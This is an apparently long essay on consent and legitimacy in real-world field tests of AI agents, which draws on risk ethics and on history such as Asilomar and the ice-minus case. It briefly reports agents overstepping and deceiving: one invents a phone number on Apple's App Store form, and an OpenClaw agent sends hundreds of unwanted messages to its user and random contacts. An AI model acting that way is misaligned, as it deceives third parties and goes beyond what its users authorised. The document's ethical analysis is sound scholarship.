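# Legitimacy and consent for real-world field testing of autonomous AI agents

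## AI agents, field tests, consent and legitimacy

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as sending messages, running code or buying things, with little human direction. A field test is a trial in which the thing tested can affect people or systems outside the tester's control. With an agent, anyone who has an internet connection and an email account can run a field test, and the people the agent emails may never learn that they took part. Long before AI agents existed, doctors and biologists had to decide whom to ask before trying something in public. Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from medical research ethics, and parts of it fit agents badly.

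### What an agent does

Most agents are built around a language model, which is software that takes in text (often images too) and produces text. Other software turns that text into action. In *How the AI Village works*, Binksmith describes this process in a project where more than fifteen agents share a group chat, each with its own computer and email account. The goal can be as short as "Organise an event!" The software sends the model a prompt containing a description of its situation, a list of tools, the notes it has kept and the latest events. The model replies by choosing a tool, for example to click, type or send a message. The software carries out the choice, takes a screenshot and sends it to the model in a new prompt, and the cycle repeats for hours.

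*How are AI agents used?* (2026) separates three properties of AI agents. Autonomy is how far the agent works without outside direction, goal complexity is its ability to break a large objective into steps and adapt the plan, and the action space is the set of things it can do. Autonomy depends on how someone configures the system, not on which tools it has. The same model with the same email account might ask for approval before each message or send 200 without asking, so whoever configures it also makes a decision that affects strangers.

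Suppose a small company wants to test its new agent on an open-ended task. An employee tells it to organise a neighbourhood event and leaves it running. Over two days, the agent gathers 200 email addresses from local websites and writes to all of them, posts an announcement on a residents' forum, and books a hall for a Saturday evening. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes a similar real case, in which four agents spent weeks emailing venues and writing a story, and 23 people came to hear it in San Francisco in June 2025.

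### Why testers want agents in the open

The company could have run a sealed test, with imitation inboxes and a copy of the hall's booking page, so that nothing left its own machines. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that standard sealed tests can both overstate and understate what agents can do. Developers can train for any task that is specified precisely enough to score automatically, so scores may exceed ability. Agents also fail because of mundane obstacles, such as CAPTCHAs, and then scores understate their ability.

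Kapoor and colleagues therefore had an agent build a simple breathing-exercise app and take it through Apple's review onto the App Store. The agent built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple's decision came ten days later. The test cost roughly $1,000, all but $25 of which went on checking whether the decision had arrived. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up. Apple still approved the app, which also had a sound switch that did nothing. A test on a copy of the App Store could have revealed the invented number, but it could hardly have shown what Apple's reviewers would approve.

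Some researchers view sealed tests more favourably. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) cites WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites, as both realistic and reproducible, and treats controlled and live tests as complements. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) calls for dynamic, real-world tests but counts safety sandboxes among the ways to run them. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on what the tester has to copy. A tester can copy a booking page fairly well but not two hundred neighbours, because simulated neighbours ignore, misread or resent an email only in the ways the tester thought of. The case for open testing is therefore strongest for the part of the test that involves people who have not agreed to it.

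A trial with willing participants avoids some of the difficulty. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira and colleagues, describes a live laboratory study in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents, sometimes trying to make them misbehave. The agents had email accounts, file systems and access to a chat service. The event company could likewise recruit 200 volunteers who agree to receive whatever its agent sends. Volunteers know that a machine is writing to them and will probably read more patiently than strangers would. These differences hardly matter for testing whether the agent can keep an accurate guest list, but they make the trial unsuitable for learning whether strangers would take the invitation for a fraud.

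In an open field test, the agent emails people who have not agreed to take part. The same thing happens in ordinary deployment when a customer buys the agent, asks it to organize a party, and it sends the same message to the same 200 strangers. With software, almost the only differences between a test and deployment are the sender's purpose and whether anyone records the results. Kapoor and colleagues face this problem when they discuss Anthropic's use of agents to find security flaws in the Firefox browser, which led to fixes in a real-world setting. They count such work as an evaluation only when someone documents the agent's role systematically and in public. That rule is sensible for surveying evaluations, but it would work poorly for deciding whom to protect because a company could avoid it by documenting nothing.

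The same difficulty arises when people experiment with agents privately. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) describes how Chris Boyd, a software engineer, tried out an open-source agent at home and gave it access to a messaging app. The agent sent more than 500 messages to Boyd and his wife and also spammed random contacts. It is hard to say whether Boyd was testing the agent or using it, but the contacts received unwanted messages either way.

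### Who can lose what

The operator is the company that runs the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines the user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. In the example, the user is an employee of the operator, so the people with most control over the test have only the company's money and reputation at stake. An outside customer would have more to lose, though they would still have chosen to use an agent. In *AI can plan your dream event*, Konsel-Taylor (2026) describes weddings and holidays that cost families thousands of dollars in savings, and asks who is responsible when a booking goes wrong.

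A third party is someone who is affected by a test but neither runs nor uses the agent. The 200 recipients are third parties. If each spends three minutes on the email, the test has used ten hours of their time. A recipient who believes a false detail may also turn down another invitation or pay for a stall at an event that never happens.

The hosts of a test, meaning the owners or communities of the places where it happens, are also third parties. The hall's owner may turn away a paying customer and then have no booking that Saturday. The forum's moderators must work out whether the post is spam, and its members may trust the next announcement less. Kapoor and colleagues were considerate of their host, Apple. They stopped their two dry runs before submission to avoid adding to Apple's review queue, and they disclosed their results to Apple four weeks before publishing them. This gave Apple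 time to prepare for a wave of agent-made apps, though telling a host about results is different from asking beforehand.

Bystanders are also affected, such as the choir that wanted the hall that night and the residents across the road who will hear the music. They receive nothing from the agent and may never connect their loss with it.

None of these people gave the agent its instructions. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue that the consent of the person who did cannot settle whether the agent's action on someone else is legitimate. For example, access to a shared calendar does not give an agent authority to cancel a colleague's meeting. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents they examined, 30 clearly showed effects on third parties, but only one clearly showed a way to challenge an agent's action. They acknowledge that companies may have unpublished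 procedures. An affected person would need to know at least what the agent did, which organisation is responsible and how to get a correction, and an invitation signed by a made-up party committee provides none of this information.

### Informed consent and its collective forms

Informed consent is free agreement, given beforehand by a person who understands what is proposed and can later withdraw without penalty. The person must first be informed, and *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research* (Singh, 2019) quotes World Health Organization guidance that researchers must advise people of "all risks, costs or inconveniences" they may bear. The person must also understand this information, and a line of small print about an experimental system does little to help. Finally, the agreement must be voluntary, which is doubtful for a hall manager whose largest client is the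 company running the test.

An unsolicited email asking for consent cannot itself meet these conditions, because the recipient has to give it some attention before they can agree. Few people would object to one honest inquiry, but everything the agent sends or does without making one is a problem.

Kolopack, Lavery and colleagues (2017), in *Informed consent in field trials of gene-drive mosquitoes*, describe consent as a way for people to authorise acts that would otherwise violate their rights: giving someone an experimental drug without it would normally be battery. They conclude that the duty to obtain it covers research subjects and not everyone nearby. On the definition they adopt, a researcher makes someone a subject by

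- intervening on them directly,
- deliberately manipulating their surroundings so as to affect them,
- contacting them to collect data, or
- obtaining identifiable private information about them.

Living near a release of modified mosquitoes meets none of these criteria. In the neighbourhood event, the definition plausibly covers the 200 recipients and the hall manager, because the agent contacts them for the company and the company studies their replies. It does not cover the choir or the residents across the road.

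Under the international guidelines for health research that Singh quotes, an ethics committee may waive consent even for research subjects if the study would be impractical without the waiver, has important social value and poses no more than minimal risk. A company testing its own product might struggle to show that the test has important social value, and it may not have an ethics committee.

Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, points out that extending individual consent to every bystander would require unanimity, and that nearly all research has some effect on large groups who will never be unanimous. Philosophers have long disputed whether imposing a small risk needs consent at all. The usual substitute is community authorization, in which a group agrees to a test through a procedure it recognises, in place of agreement by each member. A residents' forum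 could do this because it has moderators and rules and can hold a vote, but the 200 recipients have in common only that an agent found their addresses, and nobody can speak for them as a group. Steel also doubts that the relevant community has a natural boundary, because research on one group usually affects the interests of others.

Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) is the standard under which Indigenous peoples decide on projects affecting them before the projects begin. Like community authorization, it is collective, but it belongs specifically to Indigenous peoples. *Providing a policy framework for responsible gene drive research* (2020) observes that the consent process in the Convention on Biological Diversity, an international treaty, focuses on Indigenous Peoples, and that guidelines give no clear framework for how other communities should accept or refuse a field trial. Testing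 an AI agent in a neighbourhood does not by itself entitle its residents to invoke FPIC.

### Legitimacy, and what resembles it

Legitimacy is the standing of a person or body to make a decision that binds others, whatever the decision's merit or popularity. People easily confuse it with legality, expert approval, public acceptance or good results, because these often accompany it. An email study from 2021 shows that they do not always occur together.

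Researchers at Princeton University and Radboud University emailed websites to learn how they handled requests under European and Californian privacy law. Some messages imitated inquiries from ordinary users. According to MediaPost's *Princeton To Delete Data From Botched 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study*, the emails did not mention Princeton or research, asked for an answer within 45 days, and left some recipients afraid of regulators or lawsuits. Boing Boing's *Princeton study tricked small websites into thinking they could be sued* (2021) quotes a privacy lawyer who said that many small operators would have to pay outside counsel to draft a reply.

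The study had a respectable aim, and the researchers had consulted their ethics board. Princeton University says on the study's website that the board determined this was not human subjects research because it concerned the practices of websites. *FLOSS developers and open web activists are people too* objected on behalf of volunteers who run independent services. The legality of the emails was also disputed, and at least one recipient told the team that the emails broke US anti-spam law. Jonathan Mayer, the lead researcher, apologised and stopped the study, and the team deleted the responses.

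The study had a useful purpose and a form of expert clearance, its legality was uncertain, and public acceptance disappeared once people knew what had happened. None of this settles who had the standing to commit strangers' time and legal fees. The ethics board had authority over Princeton's researchers but not over the people who ran the websites. Public acceptance would not have given the researchers that standing either. If no recipient had ever found out, nobody would have complained, but the decision would still have been the researchers' own. Nor do good results confer standing. Even if the neighbourhood party were a delight and the hall turned a profit, the company would still have taken ten hours from people who had not offered them. Conversely, if a town council votes by proper procedure to host a test that goes badly, its decision is wrong but still legitimate.

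Steel ties legitimacy much more closely to legality, arguing that in a functioning democracy, research that follows the law already has the community's permission because citizens control the law through their governments. Consulting people directly can make the research better or more respectful, but in Steel's view permission doesn't depend on it. Steel makes an exception for states that are plainly abusive or indifferent towards the group in question. Singh, by contrast, lists creating legitimacy among the purposes of engaging a community.

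Steel's argument is persuasive against requiring a local vote for every test. It is less convincing when an agent sends email across borders, because the recipients may have had no say in the law the sender obeyed.

### Shared exposure and reversibility

Shared exposure is a risk that a tester cannot impose on willing people in a place without also imposing it on the unwilling. Singh describes a trial in rural Pakistan in which teams sprayed insecticide in all the living quarters, storerooms and animal quarters in sectors of about 2,000 people each. An individual refusal would have been futile because residents could hardly have avoided the insecticide. The researchers instead obtained permission from village elders.

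The company can remove any address from the event agent's mailing list without affecting the others, but it cannot limit forum posts to willing members or party noise to willing neighbours. Software testers can therefore often choose whom to expose, while the spraying teams could not choose house by house. Testers keep that choice only if they limit the agent's tools, because an agent with open access to email picks its own recipients. The AI Village's staff, for instance, now require agents to get approval before contacting people who have not written first.

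Reversibility also varies by action. Shi and DiFranzo ask developers to state in advance which, if any, of three things someone can do about an action's effects: reverse them, pause them or compensate for them. They judge this by the consequence rather than the command, since restoring an old version of a file does not recall a release that people have already downloaded. They want more evidence and independent review before actions that are harder to repair. They also note that a confirmation that arrives after payment or delivery records consent too late.

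The company can probably cancel the hall and pay the owner's fee. It can delete the forum post, but people will already have read it, and it cannot take back the 200 emails. The Princeton team tried to repair its own mistake by sending another round of emails to the people whose time the first round had already taken.

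## Does imposing a risk require consent? Arguments since 1974

The agent in the neighbourhood-event example will probably take up only a few minutes of most of its 200 recipients' time. One of them might pay for a stall at an event that never happens, but nobody can say before the test which one. Much of what the company imposes on each recipient is therefore only a chance of loss. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* explains that risk analysts often use "risk" to mean the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by a measure of how bad it would be. On that definition, a one-in-500 chance of losing $100 is a risk of 20 cents. This number helps in comparing risks, but it doesn't settle whether the company may impose that risk on a stranger without asking.

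### A right against risk

Much of the later debate starts from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he made respect for individual rights the main standard for judging what a state does. In the book, rights work like a boundary around a person's body and property, which others may not simply cross without permission. Breaking someone's arm crosses the boundary, but does an act cross it if the chance of breaking the arm is one in a thousand, or one in a million?

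If the right not to be harmed without consent rules out any chance of harm, it forbids ordinary activities such as driving, which puts pedestrians at some risk, and cooking, which might set fire to the flat upstairs. The ban would also restrict the people it was meant to protect, since they drive and cook too. If the right rules out only harm that is certain, a stranger may play Russian roulette on you, because with one bullet in six chambers you will probably live. Nozick points out that a train may endanger a passer-by as much as Russian roulette with a large enough number of chambers, yet a society might allow the train and forbid the game because it values trains more. So the size of a risk can't fully explain whether it is allowed, and somebody has to judge what the activity is worth.

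Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* that Nozick's larger project of deriving a minimal state from individual rights fails at every step. The puzzle about risk arises for anyone who believes in rights against harm, even if that project fails.

### If everyone had to agree

Suppose a test puts 1,000 people at risk, the tester needs all of them to agree, and each independently refuses with probability 1%. On average ten people will refuse, and the chance that all agree is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. Even with 200 people, the chance is only about 13%. To have an even chance with 1,000, the tester would need a refusal rate of about 0.07%.

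Neighbours talk to each other and trust the same people, so they tend to agree or refuse together. This makes unanimity more likely than if refusals were independent, as in the calculation. But one firm objector can still stop the test, and someone who knows that a single refusal is enough may hold out for payment.

The calculation matters only where people share the exposure, as with the party's noise but not the mailing list. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, Van de Poel (2015) similarly distinguishes nanoparticles in sunscreen, whose risks fall largely on individuals, from a nuclear meltdown, whose risks are collective. Requiring individual consent to a collective risk would let any one person veto it, however large the benefit to everyone else.

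### Compensation and thresholds

Nozick sets out three policies for a risky act. A society can forbid the act outright, even when it turns out to harm nobody, permit it if the person who does it compensates those who are harmed, or permit it if that person compensates everyone who faced the risk. The third policy is fairer if facing the risk is itself a burden, but working out who owes what to whom would be enormously expensive. The second is much cheaper to run, and it lets people act when they cannot identify the victim beforehand.

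Some harms fit this approach badly. People fear assault even when they know they would be fully compensated, and those who were afraid but escaped get nothing. Nozick argues that paying victims to keep quiet would not remove the fear, because people would still know that the system allowed such acts. By contrast, someone who knows that a stranger may borrow their car next month, and will compensate them for every inconvenience, need not spend the month worrying. A cancelled hall booking is more like the borrowed car, while the emails that led website owners to fear lawsuits in the Princeton study were closer to the assault.

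Another difficulty is deciding how much compensation to pay. Nozick distinguishes full compensation, which is just enough to leave the person glad that the event happened, from market compensation, which is what they would have secured by bargaining beforehand. A tester who pays only full compensation keeps all the gains from the exchange, because the other person had no chance to negotiate for a share.

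Compensation also requires someone to find the victims, or the victims to find the tester. Nozick notes that if somebody imposes a cost of 20 cents on every person in the United States, no one will find it worthwhile to sue, although the total is tens of millions of dollars. *Prototype Ethics* (Mollen, 2025), a doctoral dissertation on the research ethics of testing technology in public, describes an extreme case. France tested nuclear weapons in the Algerian Sahara around 1960 and offered compensation in 2010, by which time many of those affected had died or were hard to identify. Nomadic communities had meanwhile made jewellery and kitchen utensils out of contaminated scrap. A company testing an AI agent could pay the people it emailed for their time, because the agent keeps a list of them, but the agent has no list of people who wanted the hall and found it taken.

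A threshold would avoid these payments for small risks, because people would need consent only for risks above a certain size. Nozick considers a threshold in expected harm, so that a more severe harm reaches it at a lower probability. It could be set at the smallest harm that violates a right when the harm is certain. But defenders of natural rights have traditionally held that stealing even a penny violates a right. If the threshold is one cent, a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10,000 loss reaches it, which makes the rule nearly as restrictive as the strict right. Nozick doubts that this tradition can justify a higher threshold on principle.

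An arbitrary threshold may be acceptable, as it is for speed limits, but a more serious problem is that small risks add up. Suppose the threshold is a one-in-10,000 chance of serious loss, and 1,000 companies each run a test that exposes the same woman to just under that. Her chance of at least one serious loss is about 9.5%, though no company has crossed the threshold. One company could also expose each of a million people to the same risk, and about 100 of them would be expected to suffer a serious loss. Applying a threshold also requires a probability to compare with it, and people very rarely know probabilities with certainty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone testing a new agent may have little more than a guess.

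### Hypothetical consent and fair exchange

Another reply is that people would agree to small risks if anyone could ask them. Nozick discusses a version from the legal philosopher Charles Fried, in which people would choose a system that lets them impose "normal" risks of death on each other over one that forbids all such risks. For example, I accept the danger from your driving, and in return I may drive. No one explicitly agrees to this exchange, but it seems good enough to assume that they would.

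Nozick objects that a child who dies in a road accident has received no benefit comparable to the driver's. It hardly helps that every adult was once a child who faced the same danger. People who will never run an AI agent are in a somewhat similar position, since they bear risks from a pool that gives them little benefit. The risks of a new technology are also hard to call "normal".

More generally, a prediction that someone would agree carries little weight once that person has said no, and a tester who can ask but prefers to predict seems to be avoiding the answer. Hypothetical consent is more plausible when the matter is trivial and asking is impracticable. Mollen cites a proposal by Sommers and Miller that would let researchers leave deceived participants uninformed afterwards only if telling them is impracticable, the deception is innocuous and no reasonable person would object to being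 involved. The Princeton emails would fail at least the second condition.

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, Hansson (2003) justifies imposing risk by an actual exchange of benefits. He argues that everyone has a prima facie moral right not to be exposed to risk, but that an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage can outweigh this right. Road traffic might qualify for someone who travels or receives deliveries by road. A factory that pollutes one village for the benefit of another would not.

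Suppose the event agent saves ten customers $100 each and costs 200 recipients $2 each. The total benefit is $1,000 and the total cost is $400, so the test passes an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Mollen quotes a distinction from Hansson's later work between this collective weighing and individual weighing, which requires each person's benefits to outweigh their own risks. Under individual weighing the agent fails, unless the recipients gain at least $2 each from the party or from some wider exchange that includes it.

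Fair exchange seems to explain better than the other replies why driving is acceptable and dumping waste on a neighbour isn't. But someone has to decide whether the system works to a particular person's advantage. If that person decides, anyone can again veto a risk by denying that the system benefits them. If someone else decides, they may count street parties as a benefit to a resident who hates them.

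### Who may decide for everyone

Nozick recognised that choosing which risky activities to allow would require a central body entitled to choose, and that a world without government has none. Most people do have governments, so a legislature or town council could permit a test on everyone's behalf, which is close to Steel's view of lawful research. One person's refusal would then no longer block a test. The same body could also limit the total number of tests, which helps with risks that add up.

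However, a majority can vote to impose a risk on a minority. If 600 of 1,000 residents want a street party and the other 400 live where the music is loudest, counting the votes correctly does not protect the 400 from the noise. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, suggests sorting people by whether they are exposed to the risk, benefit from it or make the decision, and looking for troubling combinations of these roles. The event company decides and benefits. The hall's owner bears some risk but earns a fee, while most email recipients only bear risk. If the councillors who approve the party all live across town, their vote does not correct this imbalance.

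### Society as a laboratory

These replies mostly assume that someone can describe the risk in advance, which is often impossible with a new technology. David Collingridge described the resulting difficulty in 1980: people learn a technology's social effects only after it has become hard to change. One response is to introduce the technology gradually and watch what happens, which amounts to an experiment on the people who live with it.

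Martin and Schinzinger took this view in their textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, first published in 1983, and concluded that engineers need the informed consent of those affected. Krohn and Weyer made a similar comparison in their 1994 article *Society as a laboratory*, though van de Poel describes their main concern as the unpredictability of the risks. When engineers cannot identify the individuals affected, Martin and Schinzinger accept consent from a group representing people with similar interests, concerns and exposure. Engineers must first publish widely, in understandable form, the information a rational person would need.

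Van de Poel raises two problems with this. First, Martin and Schinzinger do not make clear whether the group must be unanimous. If it must, each member still has a veto, and if a majority is enough, it is doubtful that the result is still informed consent. Second, the information a rational person would need may not exist yet. Medical researchers, by contrast, usually know what a treatment might do, even when they cannot say how likely each effect is.

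Van de Poel therefore asks what consent was supposed to protect. He sorts the rules in three codes for research on human subjects (the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the US Common Rule) under four principles of medical ethics, then adapts them to technology, arriving at sixteen conditions.

| Principle | Van de Poel's conditions |
|---|---|
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits; monitoring that respects privacy; ability and willingness to adapt or stop; containment of risks as far as reasonably possible; deliberate, gradual scaling up; flexibility, without locking society into the technology; no undermining of resilience |
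| Beneficence (doing good) | A reasonable expectation of social benefit; clear responsibilities for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment |
| Respect for autonomy | Information for the subjects; approval by democratically legitimised bodies; subjects' influence over the experiment; subjects' ability to withdraw |
| Justice | Exclusion, extra protection or particular benefit for vulnerable people; fair distribution of hazards and benefits; reversal of harm or, failing that, compensation |

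When individual consent is impossible, van de Poel asks for public information and democratic approval. So that the majority cannot simply sacrifice a few people, he also asks that subjects be able to influence the experiment and withdraw from it, and that the justice conditions be met. He does not require proof that the benefits exceed the risks, because nobody can compare them without knowing both.

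The framework also covers tests that nobody calls tests, because Van de Poel counts a technology as experimental when there is little operational experience with it. A company therefore cannot escape the conditions by keeping no records. This definition makes the idea of an experiment very broad, and Mollen notes that some critics think the word has lost its analytical value.

Withdrawal is the hardest condition to meet when exposure is shared. A resident can escape the party only by going out for the evening. If their objection could stop the music, we would again be requiring unanimous consent. Van de Poel can allow for this because he treats every condition as prima facie and warns against using the list as a checklist. That seems right, but someone must then decide when the withdrawal condition can be overridden, and he says little about how to organise that decision.

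### Tests that people can avoid only at a cost

In a chapter written with Michael Klenk, Mollen describes how a public test changes people's choices. Researchers in the Dutch city of Eindhoven tested coloured lighting intended to reduce aggression in a nightlife street. Before the test, people could visit the street without taking part in a lighting experiment. During it, they could refuse to take part only by staying away. Mollen calls this tying together of two previously separate options "coupling". Visitors could learn about the test from a sign on a lamp post, but they still couldn't visit the street without taking part.

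One might reply that this kind of coupling is common. A toll road ties driving to paying, and few people think it needs each driver's consent. Mollen answers that drivers know about the toll, and that a road built as a toll road never offered free passage. But a free road can become a toll road, and Mollen accepts that this may raise similar questions. Coupling by itself therefore seems a reason to look more closely at a test rather than a reason to forbid it. How much it matters depends on what people must give up to avoid the test, how dangerous the test is and how much control they have.

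Withdrawing is especially hard for residents of experimental homes on the Delft University of Technology campus, who live among the technologies under test and would have to move house. Mollen considers paying for the move but prefers to limit such homes to temporary visitors, who can stop taking part by going home. Testers can sometimes let people use a service without taking part in the test at all. When Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport tried boarding by facial recognition in 2017, it used one gate and only volunteers went through it.

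Even a tester who wants to offer such choices may not know whom to offer them to. Mollen calls this the identification problem and argues that it affects much more than consent. Researchers who do not know whom they affect cannot weigh each person's risks against that person's benefits, protect vulnerable people, or explain the test afterwards. The problem is worse in a street than on a website, where the operator can see which accounts a test reaches. Mollen quotes McDermott and Hatemi's reply to researchers who say consent is too difficult to obtain: "If one can manipulate millions, then one can consent millions." This reply has some force against a company whose agent can write 200 personal invitations, but it does not help the company find the choir that wanted the hall.

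For tests where individual consent is impossible, Mollen sees three options. Researchers can redesign the test so that they know who is in it, though they may then learn less about the real world. They can look for a strong enough reason to override each rule they break, and there may be many. Or they can develop new rules and independent oversight suited to public tests, which is the option Mollen favours. The dissertation lays out a basis for such rules but does not write them.

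### Who counts as affected

All these proposals need some idea of who is affected. Mollen counts a person as involved when a test influences them or their surroundings, whether or not the researchers intended it. This definition includes the choir and the residents across the road, whom Kolopack and colleagues' definition of a research subject leaves out, but it has no obvious limit. If the choir moves to another hall and displaces a chess club, the test has influenced the chess club too. Mollen notes similar disagreement about where a "community" ends in gene drive trials, which makes community authorization hard to put into practice.

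We may need different boundaries for different rights. The unanimity calculation gives us reason to keep the group with a veto very small. The group with only a right to information and a chance to object can be much larger, because an extra objection does not stop the test. The company could reasonably ask the hall's owner for permission, post a notice for the street and offer the chess club only a way to complain.

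The hardest cases involve people who object on moral grounds but face no physical risk. Physical risk is too narrow a test of harm. Van de Poel defines harm as an adverse effect on someone's interests, and people have interests in their privacy and in not being deceived. If an agent fools someone into thinking it is human, that person has a complaint of their own, even if they lose no money.

A person may also object to a test that does nothing to them, for instance because they think machines should not organise community life. On Nozick's account, an act must cross someone's boundary before we can ask whether to forbid it. He is less certain about things that nobody owns. He says it would be undesirable for a polluter to turn the sky a murky grey-green high above everyone's property, but does not address such cases further. The Saami Council's objection to a planned balloon test over northern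 Sweden is a real case of this kind. The objection had more to do with the purpose of the research than with danger from the flight.

It is more defensible to treat a moral objection as a claim to be heard by whoever decides for the group, before they decide, than to treat it as a veto or ignore it. If every moral objector had a veto, one person anywhere could stop almost anything, including a neighbour's harmless religious practice. But objections should still be heard, because a shared sky or a town's way of life can matter a great deal to people who own no part of it. A moral objection supports a refusal only when the test would use something that is the objector's to withhold, such as their land, data or attention. The resident who dislikes machine-made parties can therefore insist that the agent not write to them, and can ask the forum's moderators to ban its posts, but cannot forbid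 it to write to a neighbour who has agreed.

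## Engineered microbes, 1974–1987: containment levels and the first local refusals

In 1974, the year Nozick published his puzzle about risk, biologists faced a practical version of it. They had recently learned to splice DNA from one organism into another's, making recombinant DNA. Nobody knew whether bacteria altered this way could make people ill or disturb other living things if they escaped a laboratory. If so, the laboratory's neighbours would share the risk whether or not they had agreed to the research.

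### Asilomar and the levels of containment

Scientists in the field called for a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments until an international meeting could consider the hazards. The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar Conference Center in California, according to the D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985). The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) sets out two principles: researchers should make containment an essential part of an experiment's design, and its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Containment means physical, biological or technical limits that keep the thing tested and its effects inside a chosen boundary.

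The rule is sensible, but somebody has to estimate the risk. At Asilomar, that was mostly molecular biologists, many of whom wanted to run the experiments. A few lawyers and some journalists attended, but nobody represented the towns around the laboratories. The biologists deserve credit for pausing their own work, and few other people could have judged how likely an altered bacterium was to survive. But knowing the biology doesn't give anyone the standing to decide how much danger the neighbours should accept.

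The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of US medical research, turned the rule into guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines set levels of physical and biological containment, and researchers who ignored them could lose their NIH funding, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1984), an earlier ruling in the same case. The physical levels ran from P1, which was ordinary careful laboratory practice, to P4. P2 added limits on who could enter and on procedures that throw droplets into the air. In a P3 laboratory, air flowed inwards and workers handled the bacteria in safety cabinets. A P4 laboratory was sealed and had airlocks, like those used for the most dangerous germs, and workers showered before leaving.

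Biological containment meant putting the DNA into a bacterium that would probably die outside the laboratory, for example because it needed a nutrient that is rare elsewhere. The lowest level allowed a standard laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The next required a strain that scientists had weakened further, and the highest required tests in realistic conditions to confirm the weakness. For some experiments, scientists could use a lower level of physical containment if they used a weaker bacterium.

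If the two kinds of barrier fail independently, their probabilities of failure multiply. If one cell in a million escapes from the room and one escaped cell in a million survives, only one in a trillion does both. But the failures may not be independent, since a careless laboratory could let cells out and also use the wrong strain. Scientists later combined barriers in a similar way for gene drives, and the idea also applies to AI agents.

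The guidelines banned some experiments, including any deliberate release of an organism with recombinant DNA into the environment. In its environmental study of the guidelines, NIH warned that a dangerous organism might multiply and spread, and that ending the experiments would not stop it.

### Cambridge appoints a citizens' board

Harvard University's plan to build a laboratory for this research brought the issue to people who had not been at Asilomar. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held two hearings before overflow audiences, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. At the second, on July 7, 1976, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that required P3 or P4 containment. It also voted to establish a review board.

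Some people wanted a board of supporters, opponents, and a few neutral citizens. The Cambridge City Manager (1976) rejected the idea in a letter to the council, expecting it to cause antagonism. The eight-member citizens' board could ask for the plans of P3 laboratories, seek advice from officials and residents, and respond to residents' concerns.

The council extended the pause while the board worked. In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research under conditions. Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, reports that Mayor Alfred Vellucci, a firm opponent, then asked to extend the ban by 90 days and got 30. In February the council, including Vellucci, voted unanimously for an ordinance, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*. The ordinance adopted the NIH guidelines and added the board's conditions, the first of which required each institution to prepare a manual of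 its procedures (Cambridge City Council, 1977). Cambridge Day (2026) calls it the first local ordinance in the country to regulate genetic experiments. A new citizens' committee then oversaw the research, and three members of the old board advised it that December (Dahl, 1977, *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*).

The Cambridge review is good evidence that people outside a field can review a technical proposal if they have several months, access to the plans and outside advice. The board agreed with NIH that the work could proceed, but added conditions. Residents did not consent individually, but their elected council made the decision, which is close to what van de Poel asks for when individual consent is impossible. The mayor's vote may mean less than it seems, since the alternative might have been research with no local rules. The universities also lost about seven months of P3 and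 P4 work to the pause. And the board had an easier question than later reviewers of field tests, which release bacteria deliberately, because it had to decide only whether Harvard and MIT could contain them.

### Ice-minus goes to court

The first such test to come close to taking place in a field used bacteria meant to prevent frost damage. Some strains of *Pseudomonas syringae*, a common bacterium on leaves, make a protein around which ice crystals form. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, plant scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, deleted the gene for it. They hoped the altered bacteria, known as ice-minus, would crowd out the natural ones and protect plants down to about −5°C (23°F).

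This purpose conflicts with biological containment. A weakened bacterium is safer because it soon dies, but it has to survive to protect a potato plant. In their proposal, the Berkeley scientists stressed that ice-minus would be more stable and competitive than similar bacteria others had made with chemicals. In a field test, the first of the two fractions above also rises from one in a million to 100 percent, because every cell is already outside.

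In 1978 NIH allowed its director to waive the ban on releases after taking advice from a committee made up mainly of scientists. Lindow and Panopoulos applied in September 1982 to treat crops at six sites. The committee voted seven to five in favour, with two abstentions, and the director postponed the decision. After the applicants reduced the number of sites to one, the committee voted 19–0 in favour, and the director approved the test on June 1, 1983. NIH had announced the proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and invited comments, but received none.

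That September the Foundation on Economic Trends, led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, and several others sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of major actions beforehand. An agency must either write a full environmental impact statement or, normally, publish a shorter assessment showing that it doesn't need one. NIH had done neither for this test. On May 16, 1984, nine days before the expected start, Judge John Sirica halted it and barred NIH from approving other releases. Sirica said he was not competent to judge the science. The problem was that NIH had no written criteria, so the standard for approval seemed to be whatever would persuade most of the committee and then the director.

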